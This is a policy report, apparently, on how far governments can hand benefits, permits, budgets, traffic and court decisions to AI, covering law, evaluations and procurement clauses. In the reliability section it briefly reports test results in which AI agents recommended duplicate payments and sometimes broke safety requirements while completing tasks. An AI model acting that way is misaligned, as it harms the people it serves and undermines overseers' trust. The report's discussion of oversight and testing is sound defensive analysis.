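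The American constitution requires due process, meaning fair treatment, before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts decide what this requires by weighing the person's interest against the risk of error and the cost of further safeguards, so an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials could do well under this test. Coglianese and Lehr expect discrimination claims to be hard to win, because the constitution generally requires proof of intent. They also think an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and testing, without tracing every step of the calculation.

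Their case is strongest for a narrow prediction that officials can compare with what later happened. It is weaker for a general language model that decides permits. The ministry writes the model's instructions, but the vendor's training also affects how the model interprets them, and the ministry may not know how. Even if the model has no interests of its own, its vendor does, and the concern in *Carter Coal* applies if the vendor saves money when the platform sends fewer cases to human reviewers.

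### What the affected person must be able to do

An applicant needs to know that software made the decision and why, add facts it missed, and reach someone with the power to change the result. Few laws guarantee all of this. Finland's 2023 rules require the authority to disclose that it decided automatically. They also require that a person who didn't get what they asked for be able to request a free review, which software may not decide.

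German authorities must consider relevant facts that an applicant provides, even if the automated procedure would have missed them. But outside tax law, the procedural codes don't specify how an applicant can ask for a manual examination. Bavaria partly addresses this by requiring authorities that fully automate a procedure to offer advice and hearings in person or by other non-digital means, and to make their contact details easy to find. A small state could copy this rule almost word for word.

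Older laws can undermine these rights. Since 1976, German law has let authorities issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment without holding a hearing, and sometimes without giving reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars now regard the exception to giving reasons as unnecessary and want to revise the exception to holding hearings. Before automating, a government should search its statutes for similar exceptions.

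The person also needs to be able to go to court, because an unlawful automated decision may remain in force until someone challenges it. Most German scholars think a decision without the legal basis required by section 35a is unlawful but not automatically void. A court may disregard the breach if the result would have been the same. If the authority had discretion that the software couldn't lawfully exercise, the defect is more serious and may make the decision void.

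Danielle Citron, an American law professor, explained in *Technological Due Process* (2008) why a formal right to appeal may not be enough. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's computer system for public benefits, in effect changing the law without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally require. People who lost benefits through systems like this often received notices that didn't explain why, and officials who heard their appeals tended to trust the computer.

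Citron accepts automation, but she wants systems to record the rules behind each decision, officials to explain why they rely on the computer, and agencies to test their software and let the public comment on it. She would also keep automation out of decisions that require discretion, a position similar to section 35a's.

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Citron more about how to judge fairness than about software. They put more weight on how often a system is wrong, while Citron puts more on whether an individual can expose a mistake. The example state shows why both matter. Suppose its officials get 3% of 600,000 decisions wrong and people manage to have half of those mistakes corrected, leaving 9,000 wrong decisions. A platform that errs in 2% of cases makes only 12,000 mistakes, but if it explains its decisions so poorly that people get just a tenth of the mistakes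 corrected, 10,800 remain, more than under the less accurate officials.

### The EU AI Act's duties for benefits and courts

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. They also include AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The list does not include AI used for building permits.

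| Duty for a high-risk system | Who must fulfil it |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and ensure suitable accuracy throughout the system's life | Vendor |
| Use relevant data and examine it for bias | Vendor |
| Design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it | Vendor |
| Assign competent staff to oversee it | Ministry or court |
| Assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use | Ministry or court |
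| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Ministry or court |
| Tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them | Ministry or court |

A ministry that builds its own system takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never those that profile individuals. A tool that sorts incoming forms might qualify for the exemption, but one that drafts refusals of disability benefit almost certainly wouldn't, even though drafting is only preparation.

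These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on July 27 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Those for benefits and courts will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Automated decisions are still regulated during the delay, because Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

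A two-year benefits pilot that starts in January 2027 would be about halfway through when the new duties begin. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market by then. Its original text gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change in design made the duties apply sooner. Cuatrecasas reports that the amendment clarifies which systems qualify. Relying on the grace period would be risky for a ministry, because replacing the underlying model during the pilot could count as such a change.

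### Paying a fixed benefit

Suppose the law gives parents $100 a month for each child under 18. Granting the money is an exercise of public power because it determines what a family receives. In Finland, an Act could probably let an outside body make the payments, since they involve no force, home inspection or penalty. A machine can also make the decision, because the child's age and the parents' residence leave almost no room for judgement. Austria already pays family allowance without an application in some cases, and Germany plans to do the same with child benefit, according to the German digital ministry's *Informationspapier MPK*.

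Ordinary software is usually the better choice here, partly because the AI Act generally does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

The main legal risk concerns families who receive nothing. If a register omits a newborn, nothing prompts the system to make a decision, so the parents get neither money nor a refusal they could appeal. The law should let them demand a written decision from an official within a fixed time. Reclaiming an overpayment needs separate analysis, because the authority may have discretion to spare a poor family.

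### Refusing a building permit

Refusing a building permit uses public power to restrict what people may do with their own land. Finland allows companies to issue routine permits under an Act, but that doesn't settle whether they could refuse a permit for a disputed building project. In the United States, a vendor could recommend a refusal if the agency made the final decision.

Full automation would face several obstacles under German law. Building law contains some measurable requirements, such as the distance from a boundary, and others that are open to interpretation, such as whether a house fits in with its surroundings. Exceptions to a local plan often involve discretion. Scholars also exclude from full automation cases in which third parties must take part or another authority must give an opinion, and building projects frequently involve both.

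A ministry can still use AI to check the drawings and prepare the file. If a law allowed it, the ministry could also automate approvals in simple cases and have an official decide every proposed refusal. If the example state did this for all its decisions and 15% led to a proposed refusal, officials would examine 90,000 files a year. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 18 people, compared with 120 if they examined every file. But an approval can also harm a neighbour, for example by reducing their daylight, so neighbours would need the same right to a human review as applicants.

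### Sentencing an offender

Most legal systems do not allow a government to hand over sentencing. Finland's constitution, in the translation published by Finlex, gives judicial power to independent courts. The Supreme Administrative Court of Finland excludes that power from the administrative tasks that section 124 allows outsiders to perform. The European Convention on Human Rights also guarantees criminal defendants an independent and impartial tribunal.

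Giving the court its own AI platform wouldn't solve the problem. Section 35a covers administrative acts, so it doesn't authorize automated sentencing, and the choice between prison and probation is clearly discretionary anyway. The AI Act allows AI to assist judges as a high-risk use, but its preamble states that the final decision must remain with a human. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of official powers in general when it ruled on Diella.

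A judge may still use software to find comparable cases or calculate the legal range of a sentence. The defence should receive the same output before the hearing, so that it can challenge an error in the criminal record or a misleading comparison in time for the judge to consider it.

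## What AI can do in budgets, transport and courts

The law may let a ministry automate a step that AI does badly. Asking whether AI can "run the budget" or "run the courts" isn't very useful, because each function consists of several steps that suit different levels of delegation. For example, a treasury pays thousands of invoices by fixed rules, but politicians argue for months over the budget that funds them.

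For each step, the table lists a delegation level that is in use in at least one place. Some of these systems are ordinary software, not AI.

| Step | Level in use | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecast | Advice | Economists' machine-learning estimates of growth |
| Ministries' bids | Advice | General office assistants |
| Allocation | Advice | The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, for policy in general |
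| Payment | Unsupervised, by ordinary software | Austria's family allowance, in some cases |
| Audit | Advice | Brazil's federal audit court |
| Traffic signals | Unsupervised, within engineers' limits | Pittsburgh |
| Timetables | Advice | Suburban trains in Stuttgart |
| Licensing | Unsupervised, by ordinary software | Vehicle registration in Germany |
| Traffic fines | Preparation | New South Wales, Australia |
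| Court filing | Preparation | Brazil's Supreme Federal Court |
| Translation | Preparation | India's Supreme Court |
| Legal research | Advice | Commercial tools for lawyers |
| Draft judgments | Preparation | Prosecutors' legal opinions in Buenos Aires |
| Court decisions | None confirmed | Nowhere |

### Forecasting revenue

A finance ministry begins a budget by forecasting growth, wages and prices, and then estimates how much each tax will bring in. Suppose the example state plans to collect and spend $2 billion. If its revenue forecast is 2% too high, it will have a $40 million shortfall, equal to the vendor's annual fee.

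The shortfall is harder to close the later the ministry finds it. Halfway through the year, $1 billion remains to be spent. If 60% of that is for salaries, pensions and debt, which the state can't cut quickly, it has to borrow the $40 million or cut the other $400 million of spending by 10%.

Machine learning can probably help a little with the first part of the forecast, economic growth. *An Algorithmic Crystal Ball* (Jung, Patnam and Ter-Martirosyan, 2018), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, tested three machine-learning methods on data from seven economies and found that they could outperform traditional statistical models. The OECD's 2025 review of AI in government cites this paper, along with work by the French finance ministry and New Zealand's central bank on estimating current growth. But tax revenue depends on more than growth. Even with a good growth forecast, a budget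 can still overestimate revenue if it assumes that people will buy as many cigarettes after a tax rise as before.

It's difficult to show that an AI forecast is good enough to replace the economists'. An annual budget provides one test a year, so 15 years of records contain only 15 results, including the pandemic. A language model trained in 2026 was also probably trained on accounts of the 2023 economy, so asking it to "forecast" 2023 mostly tests recall. The ministry should record the model's forecasts before the period begins and compare them with its own. Monthly tax receipts would provide 12 tests a year.

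Another reason to limit AI to advice is political. A government that wants to spend more can run a model with different assumptions until it gets a favorable forecast. Publishing the assumptions and every forecast, including the rejected ones, would make this harder to hide.

### Bids and allocation

When ministries bid for money, AI can check the sums, compare each bid with last year's spending and flag cases where two ministries have claimed the cost of the same building. These are good uses because an official can quickly confirm a finding if the AI points to the right page.

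Officials need to check the answers AI gives them about budgets. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to work out how much California's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got at least one attempt wrong on each of the others, and an official who asks a question only once can't tell whether it is one of those.

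Ministries can also use AI to write longer and more persuasive bids, much as citizens now do with complaints. The finance ministry could respond by requiring a short standard form covering costs, the number of people served and what would happen without the money.

In the next step, allocation, parliament decides which bids to fund. Suppose the example state has $10 million left. It could build a clinic that would give its patients a total of 100 extra years of healthy life, or a road that would save commuters 500,000 hours. Suppose too that AI has estimated both figures perfectly. The clinic is the better choice if a year of healthy life is worth more than 5,000 hours of saved commuting time, and otherwise the road is. Data about clinics and roads can't settle how many hours a year of healthy life should be worth. People disagree about that, and elections are one way of dealing with the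 disagreement.

An AI platform that ranks the two projects has to use some exchange rate, even if nobody entered one. If it learned the rate from past budgets, it will tend to favour whoever did well in them. AI can still help by showing legislators how the ranking changes as they change the rate. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor goes further and gives ministers a final recommendation on each subject. Ministers should at least ask to see the values behind it.

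Some allocation follows rules. Once parliament has made the political choice of how much each school gets per pupil, say $6,000, software can divide the money.

### Paying the bills

Once parliament has approved the money, paying an invoice mostly means checking facts. There has to be a contract, the goods must have arrived, the amount must match, and the budget line must have enough left. Two competent clerks with the same papers should reach the same answer, and an auditor can later check whether they were right. But competent people can disagree about whether to fund a clinic or a road, and an auditor can't later establish who was right.

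The exception is when a state runs short of cash. Someone then has to choose between paying the hospital's suppliers and paying the road builders, which is again a decision about allocation. Payment software should stop at that point and refer the choice to an official.

Azerbaijan's recent reforms show how much a treasury can speed up without AI. Finance minister Sahil Babayev told a conference in Baku that treasury payments now take 10 hours on average, down from at least five business days, and that the target for next year is two hours. According to Azernews' *Azerbaijan advances public finance digitization with AI, e-contracts, and treasury reforms*, state bodies have also signed more than 7,500 electronic contracts since April 2026, worth over 3 billion manat ($1.76 billion), and each now takes one business day to process.

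Despite the headline, the minister attributed these gains to electronic contracts and a digital treasury, not AI. Electronic bank guarantees replaced an approval that used to take five to ten business days. AI was mentioned only as a future tool for financial modelling, prediction and finding anomalies.

The reform mainly replaced paper, but it made payments at least four times as fast. That figure assumes the 10 hours are working hours, since five business days are 40 working hours. If the ministry counts every hour on the clock, five days are 120 hours and payments are at least 12 times as fast.

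Azerbaijan has signed memoranda with the AI firms SpaceXAI and Wonderful, so this history could soon matter in a negotiation. Suppose a vendor installs an AI payment system in 2027 and payments take two hours by the end of the year. The AI may have contributed nothing to the improvement over the old five days, because the ministry was already aiming for two hours. A government in this position should record its current speed, and the speed it expects from reforms already under way, before a vendor starts work.

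The ministry also expects to digitise up to 60% of "state budget formation". This could mean that ministries will submit their bids and contracts electronically. A member of parliament should check that software won't also choose between them.

Test results give some reason to be careful about letting AI agents pay bills. ShellBench tests agents on everyday personal tasks, with emails, receipts, outdated information and attempts at fraud. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. A treasury has cleaner records than a household inbox, so it should see fewer such mistakes. It could also use a language model only to read a scanned invoice and extract the supplier, date and amount, and use ordinary software to check them against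 the contract and block any invoice number it has already paid.

### Auditing the spending

Auditors were early users of AI. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, has for years run a program called Alice that scans public tenders and alerts auditors to possible irregularities. Spain's government has worked with the OECD on using machine learning to decide which public grants to check for fraud. Both uses are advisory, since a person investigates before anything happens to the supplier or the grant.

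Going further would cause problems even with an accurate system. Suppose the example state makes 200,000 payments a year, of which 2,000 (1%) are irregular. A system that catches 90% of the irregular payments and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones.

If each alert takes an auditor half an hour, it would take only three or four auditors to check all 11,700, and they would find most of the irregular payments in the country. But if the system froze each flagged payment automatically, it would hold up 9,900 proper payments, some of them to small firms that need the money to pay their staff.

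The audit office should also avoid using the same AI model as the treasury it audits, because a model that misreads a certain kind of invoice during payment may well misread it again during the audit.

### Traffic signals

The case for letting AI act alone is strongest in traffic control. An intersection needs decisions every few seconds, too often for a person to approve each one, and conventional signals already change by themselves. Many of these signals follow a fixed plan for each time of day, which works badly when a concert ends or a lane closes.

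In 2012 Pittsburgh tried Surtrac, a traffic-signal control system developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, at nine intersections in the East Liberty district. Detectors at each intersection count approaching vehicles, and the software groups them into clusters and calculates the order of green lights that would keep them waiting least. It then sends a traffic forecast to neighbouring intersections and repeats the calculation with new data. Engineers set limits, such as the shortest green light and the time allowed for pedestrians to cross.

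To measure the effect, the team drove a set of routes through the area at different times of day, first under the old timing plans and then under Surtrac. *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%, and estimates that emissions fell by 21%.

These are large gains for software that doesn't change the road itself. But the test covered only nine intersections and compared two periods, so differences in traffic could account for some of the result. A city that retimed its signals last year also has less to gain than one that hasn't touched them for a decade. A ministry could get firmer evidence by alternating weekly between the old and new control, which costs almost nothing once it has installed both.

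Google's Green Light project analyzes driving patterns and suggests new traffic-light timings, and a city's engineers decide which to adopt. This suits a city that can't afford new detectors, but it can't react to sudden changes in traffic, such as when a concert ends early.

### Timetables and licences

Timetables, like budgets, involve both calculation and politics. Software is good at fitting trains onto a track. In Stuttgart, Deutsche Bahn uses AI to suggest how to reorder suburban trains during a disruption, and controllers decide. Their knowledge still matters, for example when they know that a school party is waiting on a particular platform.

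Planning the annual timetable means deciding whether a village with 40 passengers a day keeps its evening bus. If an AI planner is set to minimise the average journey time, it will tend to move that bus to a busy route. Parliament or the council should therefore set a minimum service for every place before the software plans the timetable.

Licensing also involves both kinds of decision. Registering a car requires proof of identity, proof of insurance and a valid inspection, so Germany can automate it with ordinary software. Deciding whether someone with epilepsy may drive a bus requires medical evidence and a judgment about acceptable risk. AI can gather the doctors' reports and flag one that is two years old, but an official should make the decision because the applicant's job may depend on it.

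### Fining a driver

The same camera can supply data for adjusting traffic signals and for fining drivers, but errors in the two tasks have different consequences. A badly timed signal delays everyone on the street by half a minute and can be corrected in the next cycle, while a wrongful fine falls on one person, who then has to prove that the machine was mistaken.

New South Wales uses AI to catch drivers who hold a phone. The software screens photographs of passing cars, and staff check only those that seem to show an offence before the state issues a fine. In a six-month trial in 2019, the cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and found more than 100,000 drivers using phones illegally.

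The staff are there because even a small error rate would produce many wrongful fines. About 8.4 million of the vehicles had drivers who weren't doing anything wrong. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them, and nobody checked, 8,400 innocent drivers would receive a fine. Checking the flagged photographs is quick, because a person can usually see a phone at a glance.

Human review isn't foolproof, though. A Dutch driver contested a €380 fine after a camera mistook the driver scratching their head for holding a phone. According to the driver, an official had looked at the picture and confirmed the violation. To check that its staff still look closely, the agency could mix in photographs that it knows show no violation and count how many they approve for a fine.

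A government that buys an AI traffic control system should decide in advance whether the enforcement office may use images from its cameras. Connecting the traffic control system to the enforcement office's system later could be technically trivial and might not require a new clause in the signal contract. The law that authorises the signals can prevent enforcement use by allowing the data to be used only for managing traffic.

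### Filing, translation and research in courts

Court staff spend much of their time on work that comes before any judgment. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system called Victor to read incoming appeals and match them to legal questions it has already marked as recurring. The court says Victor takes about five seconds to do a job that took an employee 40 minutes or more. This is a strong case for automation, but the figure covers only speed. In the example state, a system that misplaced 2% of the 30,000 annual filings would misplace 600. Most of these would only be delayed if staff could move them to the right place, so it is reasonable to let software sort filings as long as it can't reject any.

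The OECD's 2025 review cites several other court projects, including Austria's use of AI to remove names from decisions before publication, and a tool called MARIA at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. It also cites a 2023 announcement by Peru's government of an AI system that would let judges deal only with severe or very severe cases of violence. If no judge looks at the remaining cases, the person or system rating their severity in effect decides them, and a victim whose danger the system underestimates might never reach a judge.

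Translation is a safer use when there is time to correct it. India's Supreme Court uses SUVAS software to translate its judgments into other Indian languages, and people check the results. Many more citizens can then read the law, and an error in a published translation doesn't change the original judgment. Translating evidence is riskier. If a witness says "I could have hit him" and the translation reads "I might have hit him", the difference could decide the case. A court should keep the recording and let either side call a human interpreter for a disputed passage.

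The best-known danger of using AI for legal research is that it may invent cases. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error such as an invented citation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost, according to IBTimes UK. This comparison helps a court choose between the two models, but the court also needs to know the better model's failure rate.

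Courts can easily catch invented cases, because ordinary software can look up every citation in the official database. It is harder to catch a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, because a judge or clerk still has to read the cited paragraph.

### Draft judgments

In March 2026 Ukraine announced plans for small specialised AI models that would help prepare draft court decisions and speed up cases. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026) describes a partnership with Beyond.pl, a company that will help develop and test the models and supply the computing power for training government models. Another model will serve Diia, the government's app for public services.

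The announcement contains no test results and no details of which courts will take part, what kinds of case the models will handle or what a judge must do before signing a draft. "Help shape draft court decisions" could mean the clerical task of filling in the names and procedural history, or it could mean writing the reasons and the outcome, which is most of a judge's work.

The choice of developer raises another problem, because the ministry belongs to the executive and the government is often a party in court, for example when a citizen disputes a tax bill or a soldier claims unpaid wages. If the ministry trains the model that drafts those judgments, the citizen can reasonably wonder whether the draft is impartial, even if nobody has interfered. Ukraine could reduce the problem by letting the judiciary choose the training data and approve each version. Any small state where a single vendor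 supplies both the tax office and the courts could do the same.

Better evidence comes from Buenos Aires, where the city's public prosecutors have used a system called Prometea since 2017. In some kinds of case, prosecutors write a legal opinion for the court. Prometea reads the file, finds similar earlier cases and drafts the opinion after the user answers a few questions. A prosecutor reviews the draft, and judges decide the case.

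Estevez, Linares Lejarraga and Fillottrani (2020) report in *Prometea*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, that processing time fell from 190 days to 42 for one type of housing claim and from 167 days to 38 for requests to send a case to trial.

Prometea works on repetitive cases, in which the facts vary little and earlier decisions settle the law. It is unlikely to help as much with an unusual contract dispute. The reported times also don't measure whether the opinions were as good as before. A court adopting a similar system could compare how often higher courts overturn decisions in cases with and without an AI draft. It would need to randomly assign which cases get a draft, because staff would otherwise tend to give the AI the easy ones.

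A judge who reads a finished draft first may also find it harder to imagine the opposite result. Courts could ask the judge to note a provisional view before opening the draft. Or the AI could easily write two drafts, one for each side, and leave the judge to choose between them. Either approach would use up some of the time saved, but would take far less time than writing a judgment from scratch.

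### The "robot judges"

Estonia is the country people most often name as having a robot judge. The story goes back to Wired's *Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So* (2019), which reported that the justice ministry wanted an AI to decide small claims of up to €7,000. Other outlets repeated it for years. In 2022 the ministry published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, stating that there had never been such a project, or even an ambition to have one, and that the ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

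Chinese courts use AI widely, including to prepare documents, but the Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may only assist judges and must not decide cases in their place. Some judges may not follow this rule, but under it they remain legally responsible for their decisions.

Private arbitration has gone further in using AI to decide disputes than any court is confirmed to have. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Both companies have to agree to use it, so it is a poor model for a criminal court or for a tenant whose landlord has sued.

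An official who reads about a robot judge can usually check whether the report is true by looking for a judgment it has issued. Judgments normally carry a name and must be open to appeal.

### How reliable current models are at office work

AI has become much better at office work in less time than most governments take to write a contract. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

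The agent's work still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects also differ from permit and pension cases, which are shorter and follow stricter rules. For a government, the speed of the change may matter more than the score. A ministry that signs a five-year contract today should expect the delegation levels it chooses to seem too high or too low well before the contract ends.

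The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in the October round. The November round covered six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the staff standard on any task.

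GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A ministry choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed this difference. The models also tended to keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason not to let a model grade its own drafts, even to save money on reviewers.

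Administration also depends on consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

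The fall is roughly what would happen if mistakes were random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and all the steps in a ten-step file right about 74% of the time. A model can therefore look excellent in a demonstration and still get about a quarter of such files wrong.

The test is deliberately hard, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. A typical licence renewal should go better. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This matters for government work because permit offices use site plans, treasuries use scanned invoices and traffic agencies use photographs. In the café owner's application, the AI may find it harder to read 1.4 metres off the drawing than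 to apply the rule. The office could avoid the problem by asking the applicant to type in the measurement and using the drawing only as a check.

An AI agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. UA.News reports that in ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full completed 56% of tasks in one software environment and 38.1% in another. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. A ministry therefore has to test the exact combination of model and software it will use, and check both the result and how the agent got it.

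One way to find inconsistent decisions is to run every case twice. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is a short piece of text), a case that requires reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000 costs 24 cents. Running the example state's 600,000 decisions twice would cost $288,000 a year, less than 1% of the vendor's fee. Using an agent that goes back to the file ten times would cost under $3 million a year.

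Running the model twice and comparing the answers catches only mistakes that vary between runs. If the model misapplies a rule, it will probably do so both times. Officials also have to settle the cases where the two answers differ. If that is 5% of cases, they have 30,000 extra files a year, which at 20 minutes each is work for six people.

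## Safeguards to write into the contract

A delegation level or an error rate binds a vendor only if the contract contains it. No public template covers everything a government needs, but several are useful starting points. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) covers testing, logs and audits in the most detail. It is a voluntary template that a buyer attaches to a larger agreement, and it leaves the liability cap, termination and step-in rights to that agreement. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells (2025) criticises the official commentary for giving buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the larger agreement.

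In the United States, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) lists the subjects that federal agencies' AI contracts must cover. This memorandum from the White House budget office, known as M-25-22, mostly leaves the wording to the agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal bodies, has since written its own clause. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final version in September. The final version covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) updated GSA's general terms for commercial software, which apply alongside the clause.

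| Clause | Where to start | What the buyer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | EU clauses | The delegation level of each function |
| Signature | EU clauses on human oversight | The post that signs |
| Errors | EU clauses and the US memorandum | The numbers |
| Logs and audit | EU clauses | Direct access for the national auditor |
| Model changes | GSA's clause | A test that the new version must pass |
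| Data | GSA's clause | Who owns the logs and converted rules |
| Liability | GSA's clause, for shutdown costs | Who pays for wrong decisions |
| Step-in right | None of these texts | All of it |
| Termination | GSA's general terms | What the vendor receives |
| Exit | GSA's clause | A rehearsal |

### Scope and delegation level

The contract should list each function, its delegation level and the computer systems in which the platform may make changes. For the café owner's permit, the platform might be allowed to read the register and draft letters but not to send them.

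The EU clauses define a system's "intended purpose" broadly, to include the vendor's instructions and sales materials as well as the use described in an annex. This helps a ministry whose vendor promised more in the sales meeting than the software can do. It can also help the vendor, who could cite a brochure advertising "end-to-end" permit processing to claim that automatic refusals were always part of the deal. The ministry should add a sentence giving its own list of intended uses priority over everything else. It should also correct an error in the template, where the definition of intended purpose refers to the annex on data sets instead of the one that describes the purpose.

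A strict list slows useful changes, and a vendor may charge for each amendment. But a loose one, covering permits "and related services", lets the platform spread to new functions without parliament noticing. A reasonable compromise is to let the ministry lower a delegation level by simple notice but require a signed, published amendment to raise one. Vought suggests that agencies consider asking vendors for notice before they add new AI features. For a permit office, I'd go further and require vendors to deliver every new feature switched off.

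### Who signs decisions

The contract should name the post that signs each kind of decision and bar the vendor's staff from signing. Without these terms, a permit office that lost half its staff could borrow analysts from the vendor and let them sign permits.

Under the EU clauses, the vendor must build the system so that its overseers can disregard or reverse any output and safely halt the system with a stop button. GSA's final clause is weaker. It requires "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A vendor could argue that letting officials override single cases would cost too much to be commercially reasonable. The ministry can avoid this argument by specifying the controls in the contract and testing them before it accepts delivery.

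Payment terms can undermine these safeguards. A vendor that is paid for each completed case, or must meet a two-minute target from application to answer, benefits from a screen that lets officials approve a draft faster than they can read it. The target should therefore exclude the time between the file reaching the official and the official's decision.

### Error limits

The EU clauses require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leave the figures to an annex, which contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. If a ministry signs the template without filling in the annex, the contract has no error limit.

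The figures should be separate for each function, because an average can hide a poor result in one of them. The example state makes 50,000 decisions a month. Suppose 500 of them are disability claims and the platform gets 100 of those wrong, but errs in only 0.5% of all other decisions. Its overall error rate would be about 0.7%, which meets a general limit of 1% even though it gets one in five disability claims wrong.

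The vendor shouldn't know the test questions. Vought requires agencies that run independent evaluations to use their own data, keep it out of the vendor's reach, and make it as similar as possible to real cases. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would also let the government run automated tests on the live system at any time without disclosing them. Both are sensible, since a vendor that has seen 300 test files can tune the platform to pass them.

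Performance bonuses need the same care. If the contract pays the vendor a bonus when appeals fall, the vendor can earn it by making refusals more accurate, or by writing refusal letters so vague that people don't know what to appeal against.

Vague standards are risky for vendors too. GSA's final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people will interpret this phrase very differently. A minister could use such a test as a pretext to punish a vendor or to push it towards more flattering answers about the government. A standard based on the number of wrong permits leaves less room for this.

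### Logs and audits

Logs record what the platform did with a case, which model version did it and what the official changed. The EU clauses require the vendor to create logs automatically, keep those it controls for the length of the contract, and hand them over at the end. Real-time access is optional, but a ministry should choose it, because an auditor who has to request each file from the vendor reveals which files are under suspicion.

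The contract should state explicitly who owns the logs. GSA's March draft counted logs as government data, but the final clause leaves logs and metadata out of its definition of the system's outputs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Under similar wording, a vendor could claim to own the record of how it processed a citizen's case.

The EU clauses allow an audit once a year and after any substantial modification. Auditors may interview the vendor's staff and visit its premises. The ministry pays the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach, and the vendor may not stop work because of a dispute over those costs. If the vendor fails to fix a defect by the ministry's deadline, it is in default.

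One audit a year is too few for a platform that may change every month. The audit rights also belong to the public body that signed the contract, or to someone acting for it. A national audit office investigating that body could have to ask it for permission, so the contract should give the audit office its own right of access.

Another optional EU clause obliges the vendor to help explain individual decisions to the people affected. In its fullest form, the duty covers source code and training data, which few ministries will get from a company that resells another firm's model. Insisting on them could leave a ministry with no bidders. For most permits, the ministry would need only the facts the platform used, the rule it applied, the model version, and the instructions in force that day. A ministry that drops the clause entirely may be unable to give a court the reasons for its own decision.

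### Changes to the model

GSA's final clause requires the vendor to give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If a model's maker is retiring it, the vendor has five business days to pass on the maker's notice.

The clause also requires the vendor to report any material change that makes a model less accurate or weakens its safeguards within seven calendar days, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Seven days is a long time for a platform that decides cases by itself. The example state makes 12,000 decisions in that time, so a change that raised the error rate from 1% to 3% would cause 240 extra mistakes before the notice was due.

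Notice of a new version is of little use unless the version is also tested. Vought encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. The EU clauses require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the vendor carries it out. The definition also excludes changes that the vendor foresaw in its first assessment, so a vendor could list "periodic model updates" there and later argue that replacing the whole model was one of them.

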